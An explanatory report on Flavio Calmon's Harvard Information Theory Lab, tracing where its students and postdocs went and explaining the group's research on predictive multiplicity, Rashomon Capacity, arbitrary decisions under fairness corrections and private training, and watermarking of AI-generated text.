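# Flavio Calmon's Harvard research group and the spread of its ideas through his students

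## The group, its members and where they went

Flavio du Pin Calmon is an electrical engineer at Harvard University, where he leads the Information Theory Laboratory. Information theory is the mathematics of how much one set of data reveals about another, and of how much of a message survives compression and noise. Engineers developed it for communication systems, and Calmon's group applies it to machine learning. In particular, the group studies whether a model treats groups of people fairly, what it reveals about the people in its training data, and whether its decisions about individuals are based on more than chance. More recently, the group has begun working on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

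Calmon earned his first two degrees in Brazil, in communications engineering at Brasília and in electrical engineering at Campinas, according to Harvard's *Flavio P. Calmon* page. He then earned a PhD at MIT and joined IBM Research in Yorktown Heights, New York, as its first postdoctoral fellow in "data science for social good". The IEEE Information Theory Society gave him its Massey award for young scholars in 2024. Harvard made him Thomas D. Cabot Associate Professor in January 2025, according to the Harvard Information Theory Lab's *News*, and the *Directory* of Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) lists him under the same title.

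The Harvard Information Theory Lab says on its *Research* page that it aims to develop foundational theory that guides the design of trustworthy AI. Its members prove theorems and build algorithms from them, believing that this can do far better than trial and error. The US National Science Foundation, Google, IBM, Amazon and Oracle fund the work. The group's hiring indicates where it is heading. Harvard University's *Postdoctoral Fellowship in Electrical and Computer Engineering* (2026) advertises a two-year post under Calmon for work on "alignment, privacy, and reliability in modern AI systems".

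### The basic concepts

Suppose a bank trains a classifier on old loans to predict whether an applicant will repay. The model gives one applicant, Ana, a 0.62 probability of repaying and a 0.38 probability of defaulting. These probabilities are her *score*. The bank lends to anyone whose probability of repaying is above 0.5, so Ana gets her loan.

The bank checks its models against 1,000 past applicants. The best one it can find makes 100 mistakes, an error of 10%, and the bank would settle for any model that is at most one percentage point worse. All the models within that margin form the *Rashomon set*, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. In symbols,

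$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon=\{\,h\in\mathcal{H} : L(h)\le L(h^*)+\varepsilon\,\},$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the class of models under consideration, $L(h)$ is the error of model $h$, $h^*$ is the best model in the class, and $\varepsilon$ is the margin, here 0.01.

Models in this set can disagree. Two models that make 105 mistakes each may make them on entirely different people, and so reach opposite decisions on 210 of the 1,000 applicants. If the bank used a second model from the set that scored Ana at 0.41, it would refuse her the loan, even though accuracy gives it no reason to prefer either model. Conflict among equally accurate models is called *predictive multiplicity*. If the bank kept the first model only because of the random seed used to start its training, Ana got her loan because of a choice nobody has justified, and the decision is *arbitrary*.

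*Group fairness* compares overall rates between groups, such as acceptance rates or, in other versions, error rates. If the bank accepts 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 15 points, and a fairness rule might cap it at five. The bank could meet that cap with either of its two models, because the rule doesn't restrict which women get the loans.

The remaining concept is a distance between scores. The *KL divergence* of a distribution $Q$ from a distribution $P$ is

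$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

which is zero when the two are equal and grows as they separate. With natural logarithms, Ana's scores of 0.62 and 0.41 lie 0.089 apart. A model that scored her at 0.58 would lie only 0.003 from the first. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49 are closer still, at less than 0.001, and yet one of them earns her a loan and the other a refusal. Disagreement in scores and disagreement in decisions are therefore different quantities; Rashomon Capacity, a measure that Calmon published with his student Hsiang Hsu in 2022, captures the former. The same divergence also gives a way to repair an unfair model, by looking for the smallest change to its scores that brings the gap under the cap. The group's fair classifiers work by this kind of projection.

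### The doctoral students

Hao Wang came to Harvard in 2016 from the University of Science and Technology of China and finished in May 2022 with a thesis entitled *Information Theory for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. After a few months as a postdoc, first at Harvard and then at IBM, he became an IBM research scientist in November 2022 at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, a joint venture of the two in Cambridge, Massachusetts. There he was technical lead of Synderella, a platform that generates artificial data with the statistical properties of real records. It uses differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the output depends very little on any one person's data. In December 2024 he moved to the AI innovation team of Red Hat, IBM's software subsidiary. By his own account he also kept his affiliation with the joint lab, whose page on him still lists him as a research scientist and does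 not mention Red Hat.

Hsiang Hsu studied in Taiwan, started at Harvard in 2017 and completed a PhD in computer science in May 2023. His thesis, *Information-Theoretic Tools for Machine Learning Beyond Accuracy*, covered fairness, privacy and the uncertainty of decisions. Before graduating, he interned at Pinterest, Salesforce and Apple, and held a Meta fellowship awarded to 21 of more than 2,000 doctoral candidates. He then went straight to the bank JPMorgan Chase. According to his website, he has been in its Applied Intelligence Lab the whole time, as a research scientist until 2025 and as research lead since. Papers from the bank also list him under Global Technology Applied Research. Both groups are separate from the bank's AI Research unit.

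Hsu may still hold this job. His website lists it as current, but the résumé he updated in May 2026 dates it "2023-2026". The 2026 end date may only mean "to date".

Much of Hsu's work at JPMorgan concerns machine unlearning, which tries to make a model behave as though it had never been trained on certain data. In a 2025 paper, he found that a model can pass the standard tests of forgetting and still recognise slightly altered versions of the examples it was supposed to forget. Unlike Wang, he has also continued to study predictive multiplicity.

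Wael Alghamdi defended in the same month as Hsu. He had earned a master's degree at KAUST, the Saudi science university, where he worked on wireless communication. The Mathematics Genealogy Project lists Calmon as his adviser and his dissertation as *Estimation and Optimization of Information Measures with Applications to Fairness and Differential Privacy*. His current position is unclear. The laboratory announced in 2023 that he and Hsu had gone on to positions "in academia and industry" but did not say who had gone where. Hsu's move to a bank suggests that Alghamdi went into academia, but that is only an inference.

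Lucas Monteiro Paes arrived in 2021 with a master's degree from IMPA, the mathematics institute in Rio de Janeiro. He worked on explaining model outputs, on bias and on arbitrary decisions. As an intern at IBM in the summer of 2023, he developed a method for explaining text generated by a language model, and he and seven colleagues filed a patent application for it. From May to November 2024 he was a student researcher on the safety team for Gemini, Google DeepMind's family of language models, where he worked on how models sample text and on reinforcement learning. He defended his thesis in May 2025, and the Harvard Information Theory Lab announced that he would join Apple in June. Apple had supported him as one of its 2024 scholars.

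Carol Xuan Long also started in 2021, after a degree in mathematics and computer science at New York University and an internship at Meta. An early result, which Long and Monteiro Paes obtained with Calmon and Berk Ustun in 2022, is fairly typical of the group's theorems. It concerns classifiers that use personal attributes such as sex or age group, which people provide in the expectation of better predictions. With 19 yes-or-no attributes there are 524,288 possible groups, and no one can reliably verify that every group benefits, even with data on eight billion people, roughly the world's population. In early 2026 Long was in the final year of the PhD and looking for posts starting in September, but the outcome of that search is unclear.

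Calmon advises Alex Oesterling jointly with Himabindu Lakkaraju, a Harvard researcher on explainable machine learning. Oesterling was first author of a 2024 paper on image search with Calmon, Long, Monteiro Paes and others. They proposed a way to measure whether search results represent people at the intersection of several groups, such as women of a particular race, and a retrieval method that improves this representation with little loss of accuracy. Any later post for Oesterling is not established.

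IBM appears in this record more often than any other company. Calmon was a postdoc at its Yorktown Heights centre, where Wang and Monteiro Paes were later interns, and Wang then took a job with the company. Two IBM researchers, Dennis Wei and Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy, wrote with Alghamdi, Wang and Calmon on model projection in 2020 and with Monteiro Paes on explanations a few years later. Some of the apparent spread of the group's ideas into industry therefore reflects a relationship between Harvard and IBM that predates the students' careers.

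### The postdoctoral researchers

Haewon Jeong trained at Carnegie Mellon University in coding theory, the branch of information theory that protects data against errors, and applied it to large distributed computations. As a postdoc at Harvard from 2020 to 2022, she studied how machine learning systems can discriminate against students, according to her UC Santa Barbara profile. With Wang and Calmon, she designed decision trees that make fair predictions when some people's records have missing values, without first filling in those values with guesses. She is now an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at UC Santa Barbara.

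Shahab Asoodeh came to Harvard by way of Queen's University in Ontario and the University of Chicago. Asoodeh held a fellowship at Harvard from 2019 to 2021 and has been an assistant professor at McMaster University in Canada since 2021 (Asoodeh, 2025). Neither Asoodeh's CV nor Jeong's university profile lists a supervisor at Harvard, but joint publications leave little doubt about their connection to Calmon's group. Asoodeh and Calmon also shared a 2020 grant from Oracle Labs for private federated learning, in which many devices train one model without pooling their data.

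Claudio Mayrink Verdun, a mathematician with a doctorate from the Technical University of Munich, is the only postdoctoral researcher who names Calmon explicitly, describing his work at Harvard as "under the mentorship of Flavio Calmon". He shared first authorship with three others on "AI Alignment at Your Discretion", the group's 2025 paper on the latitude that annotators and models have when guiding principles conflict. The latest news on his website is from February 2025. Tech Policy Press, a magazine, lists him among its contributors as a research scientist at MIT, which is probably the later position.

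Sajani Vithana's formal role in the group is unconfirmed, but Vithana has clearly collaborated with Calmon. Vithana's earlier publications, mostly with Sennur Ulukus, deal with private information retrieval, which means fetching a file from a database without revealing which file it is. From 2024, Vithana's co-author is usually Calmon. The list in Vithana's *Research* includes two 2025 papers with Calmon, Jeong and Viveck Cadambe on ways for many users to jointly estimate an average while each hides their own value.

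### Collaboration after Harvard

Hsu's work on two 2025 papers about watermarks for AI-generated text is the clearest example of a student continuing to collaborate with the group after his degree. He had been at JPMorgan for two years by then. Long and Dor Tsur share first authorship of both papers, and Hsu, Mayrink Verdun, Calmon and Haim Permuter are co-authors. The second paper adds Vithana and Chun-Fu Chen, a regular co-author of Hsu's at the bank.

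A language model writes by drawing each next word from a probability distribution. A watermark ties that draw to a secret key, so that anyone with the key can later recognise the text, while readers notice nothing. For example, suppose "big" and "large" are equally likely to come next. The key marks one of them at random as green, and the model picks the green one. Over many keys, each word still appears half the time, so the text is statistically unchanged. But a detector with the key finds the green word every time, compared with half the time in ordinary text.

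A watermark is hard to detect when the next word is nearly certain. If one word has a probability of 99%, a scheme that preserves the probabilities can land on green at most 51% of the time, which gives the detector almost no evidence. This happens often in computer code and factual answers. The first paper, *Optimized Couplings for Watermarking Large Language Models*, works out the best way to link the key to the choice of word in the worst case, given a minimum amount of randomness in the model's next word. The second, *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, drops the restriction to two colours. When the key assigns each word one of two values, designing a good watermark becomes a classical problem in coding theory, finding codewords as far apart as possible. When the values can be any number, Vithana reports better detection from values with a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few are very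 large. In this instance, a circle of colleagues and a set of mathematical tools carried over from Harvard to the bank, but neither paper is about fairness or multiplicity.

While at Harvard, Wang mentored two undergraduates, Lisa Vo and Winston Michalak. Michalak built a numerical solver for model projection, which made him a co-author of the group's 2022 paper on fair classification. Two more undergraduates, Raymond Feng and Luxi He, worked with Wang in 2022–2023, when he was mostly employed by IBM. Each wrote a senior thesis and published a paper with Wang and Calmon at the 2023 NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Feng was first author of a paper on fairness with missing data, and Luxi He co-wrote one on the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Wang also returned in 2022 and 2024 as a guest lecturer in Harvard's graduate course on information theory.

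At McMaster, Asoodeh taught a course on information-theoretic methods for trustworthy machine learning every autumn from 2022 to 2024. Its title closely resembles that of the tutorial that Calmon, Jeong, Asoodeh and Mario Diaz gave at the field's main symposium in 2022. One of Asoodeh's doctoral students, Behnoosh Zamanlooy, published with Calmon in 2024. Alghamdi was still writing with Calmon and Long in 2025.

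Other work by former members is unrelated to these themes, though Calmon co-wrote some of it. Long's most visible recent project uses language-model agents to play the beer game, a classroom exercise in which players run the successive stages of a supply chain and tend to over-order in response to one another. With David Simchi-Levi, Andre Calmon and Flavio Calmon, Long reported in *Harvard Business Review* in December 2025 that the agents cut costs by up to 67% compared with human teams. Wang's recent publications include a guide to fine-tuning small language models. Counting everything former members publish would therefore overstate how far the laboratory's ideas on fairness and arbitrariness have spread.

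### Joint papers, independent papers and outside use

Co-authorship with Calmon is the easiest sign of spread to find, but also the weakest. It shows that people still work with him, but not that they use his ideas independently, since he was there to supply them.

Better evidence that the group's ideas about predictive multiplicity and arbitrary decisions have spread would be a paper on those subjects that a former member wrote without Calmon. RashomonGB, which Hsu and four co-authors wrote without him in 2024, is about predictive multiplicity, specifically disagreement among gradient-boosting models. Wang also wrote papers on synthetic data without Calmon, but they continue the group's interest in privacy and do not concern multiplicity or arbitrary decisions. Even a paper like RashomonGB mainly shows that Hsu continued a research programme at a new employer, as one would expect of anyone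 with a new doctorate.

Use by people with no tie to the group would be the strongest evidence that its ideas have spread, but it is also the hardest to establish. Some researchers outside the group have worked closely with it. Berk Ustun wrote with Wang and Calmon in 2018 and 2019 and with Monteiro Paes, Long and Calmon in 2022, so a paper of his on multiplicity hardly qualifies as outside use. People with no tie to the group may have arrived at the same idea on their own, and a citation in a list of related work doesn't show whether they did. Outside use is clear only when such a person takes a definition, theorem or algorithm from the group and computes or proves something with it.

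## Measuring disagreement among equally accurate models

The statistician Leo Breiman named the Rashomon effect in 2001. He had retrained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error, each giving a different picture of the data. He concluded that nobody should rely on a single model to explain the data when many others fit just as well.

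Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, moved the question from explanations to decisions. Charles Marx was then at Haverford College and Berk Ustun at UC San Diego. They start from a baseline $h_0$, the model a developer would normally deploy, and compare it with every other model in the Rashomon set. *Ambiguity* is the share of people whose decision at least one of those models would reverse. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of decisions that could change if the developer switched to one of them. In symbols, for $n$ people,

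$$\alpha_\varepsilon=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{h\in\mathcal R_\varepsilon}\mathbb 1[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)],\qquad \delta_\varepsilon=\max_{h\in\mathcal R_\varepsilon}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb 1[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)].$$

Ambiguity can use a different competing model for each person, while discrepancy must use the same one for everyone, so ambiguity is always at least as large as discrepancy.

Ambiguity can be much higher than discrepancy. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 people, 25 at each corner of a square. The correct answer is yes at two opposite corners and no at the other two, and the model has to separate them with a straight line. No line gets all four corners right, but four different models get three right, each failing at a different corner. Any two of these models disagree about two corners, so discrepancy is 50%. But for every person, at least one of the other three models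 disagrees with the baseline, so ambiguity is 100%.

Two models can give conflicting yes-or-no answers only where one of them is wrong, so discrepancy is at most the margin plus twice the baseline's error. For the bank, with a 10% error and a margin of one point, the limit is 21%, so the 210 conflicting decisions out of 1,000 were the worst case.

For linear classifiers, Marx and colleagues compute both measures exactly by integer programming, an exhaustive search that can prove that no better answer exists. To compute discrepancy, they find the classifier within the margin that agrees least with the baseline. For ambiguity, they search once per person for the most accurate classifier that reverses that person's decision, and they count the person as ambiguous if that classifier's error is within the margin.

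They tried this on eight datasets about reoffending and missed court dates in the United States. At a margin of one percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In the COMPAS data, which the news organisation ProPublica had collected to investigate a commercial risk score, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy 17%. The competing model that produced the 17% discrepancy also disagreed with the baseline on 15% of people held out of training. For predictions of violent reoffending, 73% of African-American defendants had ambiguous predictions, compared with 37% of white defendants.

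These models are wrong about a third of the time, though, which leaves a lot of room for disagreement. The figures don't apply to a bank whose model is wrong about one applicant in ten.

Another of their results matters more for later work. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 logistic regressions with different settings instead of running the exact search, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. A partial search can show that models disagree, but finding little disagreement this way is no evidence that they agree.

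### Rashomon Capacity

Ambiguity and discrepancy compare only decisions, so they treat scores of 0.51 and 0.49 as a full conflict. In *Rashomon Capacity*, Hsu and Calmon (2022) instead measure how much each person's scores vary across models. They borrow the capacity of a noisy channel, which is the most information the channel can carry per use.

Suppose someone secretly picks a model from the Rashomon set, runs it on Ana, and draws an outcome, "repays" or "defaults", with the probabilities that the model gives. The chosen model is the channel's input and the outcome is its output. An observer sees only the outcome and tries to infer the model. If every model gives Ana the same score, the observer learns nothing about which one was used. If one model gives her a 100% chance of repaying and another gives her a 0% chance, the observer can tell which of the two was used, and the channel carries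 one bit.

The formal definition follows the same steps:

$$C(x)=\sup_{P}\;\inf_{q}\;\mathbb E_{h\sim P}\,D\big(h(x)\,\|\,q\big).$$

Hsu and Calmon assign weights $P$ to the models and find the distribution $q$ that is closest on average to the models' scores. The spread is the weighted average KL divergence of the scores from $q$, and $C$ is the largest spread that any choice of weights can give. With logarithms in base 2, $C$ is in bits. Hsu and Calmon report $2^C$, which equals 1 when all scores agree and reaches the number of classes only when, for each class, some model is certain of it.

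Take two models with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 for the positive class. By symmetry each gets half the weight, and the centre is 0.5. The divergence of either model from the centre is $0.9\log_2 1.8+0.1\log_2 0.2$, or about 0.53 bits, and $2^{0.53}$ is about 1.45. The same calculation for closer pairs of scores gives much smaller values:

| Scores from the two models | $C$ in bits | Rashomon Capacity $2^C$ | Do the decisions conflict? |
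|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.53 | 1.45 | yes |
| 0.62 and 0.41 (Ana) | 0.03 | 1.02 | yes |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.0003 | 1.0002 | yes |

The measure is designed for cases like the last row, where the models barely differ and the capacity is almost exactly 1. Ana's two scores are 21 points apart, enough to decide whether she gets a loan, but her capacity of 1.02 looks negligible. Hsu and Calmon acknowledge that the values can seem small when scores vary a lot, and they recommend reporting conflicts in scores and in decisions together.

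Jamelle Watson-Daniels, then a doctoral student at Harvard, and colleagues proposed a simpler alternative in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022). They give each person a *viable prediction range*, from the lowest to the highest score that any competing model assigns. Ana's would be 0.41 to 0.62, which a loan officer can understand without knowing information theory. Rashomon Capacity is more useful when there are many classes, because it summarizes the spread across all of them in one number.

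However large the Rashomon set is, the capacity for any one person depends on no more models than there are classes. With two classes, these are the models that give that person the highest and lowest scores. To look for these extremes, Hsu and Calmon start from a trained network and gradually adjust its weights to raise one class's score for that person, stopping when the network's overall loss leaves the margin. They repeat this for each class. On data about income, reoffending and school performance, and on a set of small photographs, this method found more spread than retraining 100 networks from different seeds.

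The search is slow because it must be repeated for every person. Retraining, the usual alternative, is also slow for large models. Both methods underestimate the disagreement, since nobody can examine every neural network within the accuracy margin.

### Cheaper searches at JPMorgan

Hsu worked on this problem after moving to the bank, in two papers without Calmon. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (Hsu, Li and colleagues, 2024) makes new models out of one that is already trained. Dropout normally switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't memorise the data, but here it is applied after training. The procedure multiplies the weights by random numbers, either zeros and ones or values scattered around one, and each draw gives a new model with almost no extra computation. Only the models whose loss stays within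 the margin count.

The theory concerns how often a draw will qualify. For ridge regression, a standard linear method, with suitably scaled features, the probability that a model with each weight deleted at rate $p$ stays in the Rashomon set is at least

$$1-(1+\lambda)\frac{pM}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights and $M$ is a bound on the sum of their squares. With no penalty, $M=1$, a margin of 0.1 and a deletion rate of 1%, at least 90% of draws qualify. There is a similar bound for neural networks, but it grows exponentially with the number of layers. It is of little practical use at the noise levels in the experiments, where the hidden layer had 1,000 neurons. The better evidence is that accuracy in those experiments stayed within 1% of the original model's.

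Hsu, Li and colleagues tested the method on six small public datasets, three financial and three medical. Producing a model by dropout was between 29 and 306 times faster than retraining one, and more than 1,000 times faster than the weight adjustment that Hsu had devised with Calmon. At the same margin, dropout usually found more disagreement than retraining did. On the bank-marketing and mammography data, dropout found plenty of ambiguity while retraining found almost none. The weight adjustment, though much slower, still found the most disagreement.

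The method misses models far from the starting point, so in very large networks it can do worse than retraining. Hsu and his co-authors suggest retraining a few networks first and applying dropout around each. The method also needs access to the weights, which an outside auditor of a bank's model often won't have.

Lenders and insurers mostly work with tabular data, for which gradient boosting is often a better choice than a neural network. Gradient boosting builds a prediction as a sum of small models, usually decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. *RashomonGB* (Hsu, Brugere and colleagues, 2024) trains $m$ alternative trees instead of one at each of $T$ steps, then assembles complete models by taking one tree from each step. This requires training $m\times T$ trees, the same as $m$ ordinary runs, but gives $m^T$ possible models. For example, ten steps with two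 trees at each give 1,024 models.

Their analysis ties the margin to the data. For a single step, with probability at least $1-\rho$, the trained model lies within

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{8\sigma^2}{n}\Big(\frac{2I(S;H)}{\rho}+\ln\frac4\rho\Big)}+\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\ln\frac4\rho}$$

of the best one. Here $n$ is the number of examples, $\sigma$ reflects how much the loss can vary, and $I(S;H)$ is the mutual information between the dataset and the trained model, meaning how much each reveals about the other. Noisier data and a less predictable training procedure both widen the margin. The margins add up over the steps, and Hsu, Brugere and colleagues also prove that the information term cannot fall as boosting goes on. Extra steps can therefore increase multiplicity as well as overfitting.

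The bound gives only a weak guarantee. With 10,000 examples, a loss between 0 and 1, and mutual information of one natural unit, the margin for one step is about 0.08 at 90% confidence. For ten steps at the same overall confidence, the margin exceeds 2, even though the loss can't exceed 1. In practice, one has to measure each assembled model's loss and discard the models whose loss falls outside the margin.

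The experiments are more persuasive. On census income data with about 1.6 million records, RashomonGB generated a model in 0.02 seconds, compared with 0.4 for ordinary retraining with the same training budget. On the income and credit-card data, it found more disagreement than retraining on all four measures tested. Results from a medical survey dataset on contraception show that this advantage comes from retraining producing too few qualifying models. Under a strict loss limit, retraining produced only one, so its measured multiplicity was zero. As the limit loosened and more retrained models qualified, the two methods' estimates converged.

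A larger pool of models also gives a developer more choice. On a smaller income dataset, the best retrained model was about 84.5% accurate, and its error rates differed by 0.01 between racial groups. RashomonGB found a model with almost no difference whose accuracy was less than one percentage point lower. Averaging 20 trees at each step reduced disagreement on a collection of 18 datasets, but made the final model 20 times larger.

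RashomonGB also searches locally. If the alternative trees at a step are nearly the same, combining them adds many models but little variety. Using three trees per step instead of two would produce 59,000 models, more than the team could store. Three of Hsu's four co-authors belonged to the bank's AI Research unit, so by 2024 the subject had spread beyond his immediate team.

### Sample size and model updates

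All of these methods require someone to choose a margin. Hsu and Calmon suggest deriving it from the uncertainty of the test, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases. An error rate of 10% measured on the bank's 1,000 past applicants has a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points, so the data can resolve a margin of roughly one point. With 100,000 applicants, the margin could be ten times narrower.

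More data won't necessarily remove the problem. *On the Inevitability of the Rashomon Effect*, a 2023 conference paper by Monteiro Paes, Calmon, Rodrigo Cruz and Mario Diaz, argues that the effect is inevitable. With finite data, some multiplicity must remain because a test cannot separate models that differ by less than its noise. According to *Why are there many equally good models?* (2026), this statistical part of the effect shrinks as samples grow. The square with four corners shows another part that does not shrink. With a million people at each corner, the four lines would still be exactly tied. Only a richer class of models, such as one with curved boundaries, would break the tie.

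When companies retrain their models on new data, the decisions about some people flip. Engineers call the share of flipped predictions *churn*. If a model with 91% accuracy replaces one with 90%, churn can be as low as 1%, if the new model only corrects mistakes, or as high as 19%, if the two models are wrong about entirely different people.

In *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models*, Watson-Daniels, Calmon, Long, Ustun and colleagues (2024) tested whether multiplicity predicts which decisions will flip when a model is updated. Using data on incomes, credit and mortgages, they simulated a large update by increasing the training data from half the dataset to all of it, and a small one by increasing it from 95% to all of it. Before each update, they flagged everyone about whom the competing models disagreed. For standard neural networks, the flags covered 73% to 85% of the people whose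 predictions flipped in a small update, but only 47% to 68% in a large one.

Most flags were false alarms. In the mortgage data, competing models disagreed about 2.1% of people, while a small update flipped the predictions for only 0.7%. The flags caught 78% of those flips, but only about a quarter of the flagged people had their prediction change. On the other two datasets, the share was a little under half. The flags may still be accurate enough for deciding whose file a person should check by hand.

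Watson-Daniels and colleagues also tried networks designed to estimate their own uncertainty. These were less stable than standard networks, with competing models disagreeing on 10% to 14% of people rather than 2% to 5%. Their uncertainty estimates did help identify the unstable cases. Changing the random seed does not make predictions more stable either, because two models from the same randomised training procedure have the same expected churn.

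### Other roots and outside use

Researchers outside Calmon's group started this field and developed several lines of work on it. At Duke University, Lesia Semenova studied the size of the Rashomon set and what it implies for finding simple models. This work led to her 2024 thesis, *In Pursuit of Simplicity*, under Cynthia Rudin and Ronald Parr. Hsu and Calmon take their definition of the set from Semenova's papers. At Google, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues had examined the effect in production-like systems under the name "underspecification", as D'Amour recounts in *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021). D'Amour later co-authored the churn paper with Calmon.

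Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) argued in *Model Multiplicity* that when many models are equally accurate, the developer is free to pick one for its other qualities. Emily Black continued this work at New York University with Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, which examines how much unfairness a developer can remove by choosing deliberately among such models.

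David Parkes and Ustun, not Calmon, advised Watson-Daniels's 2024 Harvard thesis, *The Roads Not Taken*. The thesis is therefore not a product of Calmon's laboratory, but it isn't an independent discovery either, because the work on risk scores builds directly on the 2019 paper by Marx, Ustun and Calmon.

Researchers elsewhere were using ambiguity and discrepancy within two years. *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020) applied both measures to recommendation systems, which predict what a user will like from other users' ratings. Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi (2021), in *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination*, used the measures and also the group's search procedures for maximising them.

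*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, identified 80 papers centred on the subject and lists Marx and colleagues among those that address it directly. The count of 80 indicates the size of the field, but not how many researchers compute the Harvard measures. Prakhar Ganesh is a doctoral student at McGill University under Golnoosh Farnadi, according to AIhub's *Studying multiplicity* (2026). He therefore trained outside the group, though he now has a link to it through a 2025 study of neighbouring datasets that he and Farnadi wrote with Hsu.

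Rashomon Capacity seems to have spread less than the two simpler measures. Hsu's papers at JPMorgan compute it alongside several other measures, including Watson-Daniels's range. The churn paper, which Calmon co-wrote, uses ambiguity instead. Outside researchers are still designing their own ways to search the Rashomon set. *Practical and Efficient Rashomon Set Sampling for Model Interpretability* (Li, Barnard and Deng, 2026) presents a method that looks for models with different explanations, which was Breiman's original concern.

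## Arbitrary decisions, from fairness corrections to AI alignment

Whether anyone is wronged when equally accurate models disagree is a separate question from how often they disagree. Between 2023 and 2025, Calmon and his students took up the first question in four papers on different kinds of system. All four papers claim that a system can do well on the aggregate measures its developers check while still making arbitrary decisions about individuals.

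### Fairness corrections

A bank that finds a gap in its model's error rates between groups can apply one of many published corrections, which adjust the model until the rates are nearly equal. In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2023), Long, Hsu, Alghamdi and Calmon showed that such a correction can make the model's decisions more arbitrary, even though one might expect a model that must be both accurate and fair to have less room to vary.

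Suppose the bank only has to choose a cutoff on a single score, and 0.50 makes fewer mistakes than any other cutoff, so there is no multiplicity. But at 0.50 the gap in error rates between the groups is too wide. The bank can narrow the gap by moving the cutoff either way, because the gap disappears both at 0, where everyone is accepted, and at 1, where everyone is refused. If 0.45 and 0.55 both just meet the fairness rule and make equally many mistakes, there are now two best models instead of one. Applicants who score between them get a loan if the cutoff is 0.45 and are refused if it is 0.55. Long and colleagues give an example of this form, in which the best cutoff has a gap of 0.15, the limit is 0.10, and two equally good cutoffs remain.

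Fairness doesn't limit how much models can disagree, either. Ten models with a 10% error rate can each be wrong about a different tenth of every group. All ten are then equally accurate for every group, yet every applicant gets conflicting decisions.

The team trained ten models that differed only in their random seed and applied several corrections to each. In one test, the models predicted humanities results on ENEM, Brazil's university entrance exam, for a sample of 50,000 candidates, grouped by race. The corrections cut the gap between groups from 0.28 to 0.04, and accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. But with two of the three corrections, scores varied less across seeds for half of the candidates and much more for the other half. With the third, the models agreed on about 90% of candidates, so the effect depends on the method. In another test, on predicting student performance, the uncorrected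 models mostly agreed, but after correction the predictions for about 20% of students were close to a coin flip. Mild corrections increased disagreement about as much as strict ones.

The remedy that Long and colleagues propose is to train several corrected models and average their scores. If two teams each average $m$ models, the probability that their scores for one person differ by $\nu$ or more is at most

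$$4e^{-\nu^2 m/2}.$$

This guarantee is loose. It requires nearly 900 models to be 95% sure that two averages lie within 0.1 of each other. In the experiments, 30 models were enough to return the spread on ENEM to its level before correction, and 17 were enough on data from American high schools. The averaged models also remained fair, but Long and colleagues could not prove that they always will. Averaging removes only the dependence on the seed, and someone still has to choose the type of model and the correction.

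Cooper, Barocas, De Sa and Sen had already studied arbitrariness in fair classification, using models trained on different samples of the data, and had proposed combining models. Long and colleagues, who call this the closest work to theirs, add an analysis of the arbitrariness that the fairness correction itself can introduce.

Their result also bears on the more hopeful view of Black, Raghavan and Barocas, who see multiplicity as a chance to pick a fairer model without losing accuracy. That chance is real, but picking for fairness can leave ties. The bank may have another reason to prefer 0.45 to 0.55, such as wanting to lend more, but accuracy and fairness don't favor either one.

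### Noise added for privacy

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by adding random noise during training. A parameter $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more noise and more privacy. *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) examines how this noise affects individual predictions. Hsu and Calmon wrote the paper with Bogdan Kulynych and Carmela Troncoso of EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne.

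In the simplest method, the developer trains a logistic regression and adds Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ to its weights. For someone whose log-odds were $z$ before the noise, and with inputs scaled to length one, the probability of a positive decision is

$$p=\Phi\!\left(\frac{z}{\sigma}\right),\qquad \mu=4p(1-p),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The disagreement $\mu$ is 0 if every training run gives the same decision and 1 if the runs split evenly. Ana's score of 0.62 corresponds to log-odds of 0.49. With $\sigma=0.25$, she gets her loan in 97% of training runs, and her disagreement is 0.10. If the bank makes $\varepsilon$ four times smaller, $\sigma$ rises to 1. She then gets the loan in only 69% of runs, and her disagreement is 0.86.

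For other methods, Kulynych and colleagues measured disagreement by retraining. They trained 5,000 models at each privacy level on four small public datasets about credit and health, and 50 at each level on a standard set of photographs. More privacy always meant more disagreement. The mammography data include a 56-year-old patient with a malignant tumour. Most models classified the tumour correctly at $\varepsilon=2.5$, but 42% classified it as benign at $\varepsilon=0.5$. Averages hide such cases. On the photographs at the strictest setting, mean disagreement was 0.11, but one image in twenty had 0.81 or more. In a dataset on contraception, models disagreed more about people under 30 than about those between 30 and 40.

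Some of this disagreement comes from models that learned little. On the contraception data at $\varepsilon=0.5$, average disagreement was 0.90, but the models scored only 57.5 on a scale where guessing gives 50. In a cleaner test on data the team generated, disagreement for some cases could rise from 0 to 0.8 while accuracy fell by one percentage point. Better accuracy at the same privacy level therefore won't necessarily solve the problem.

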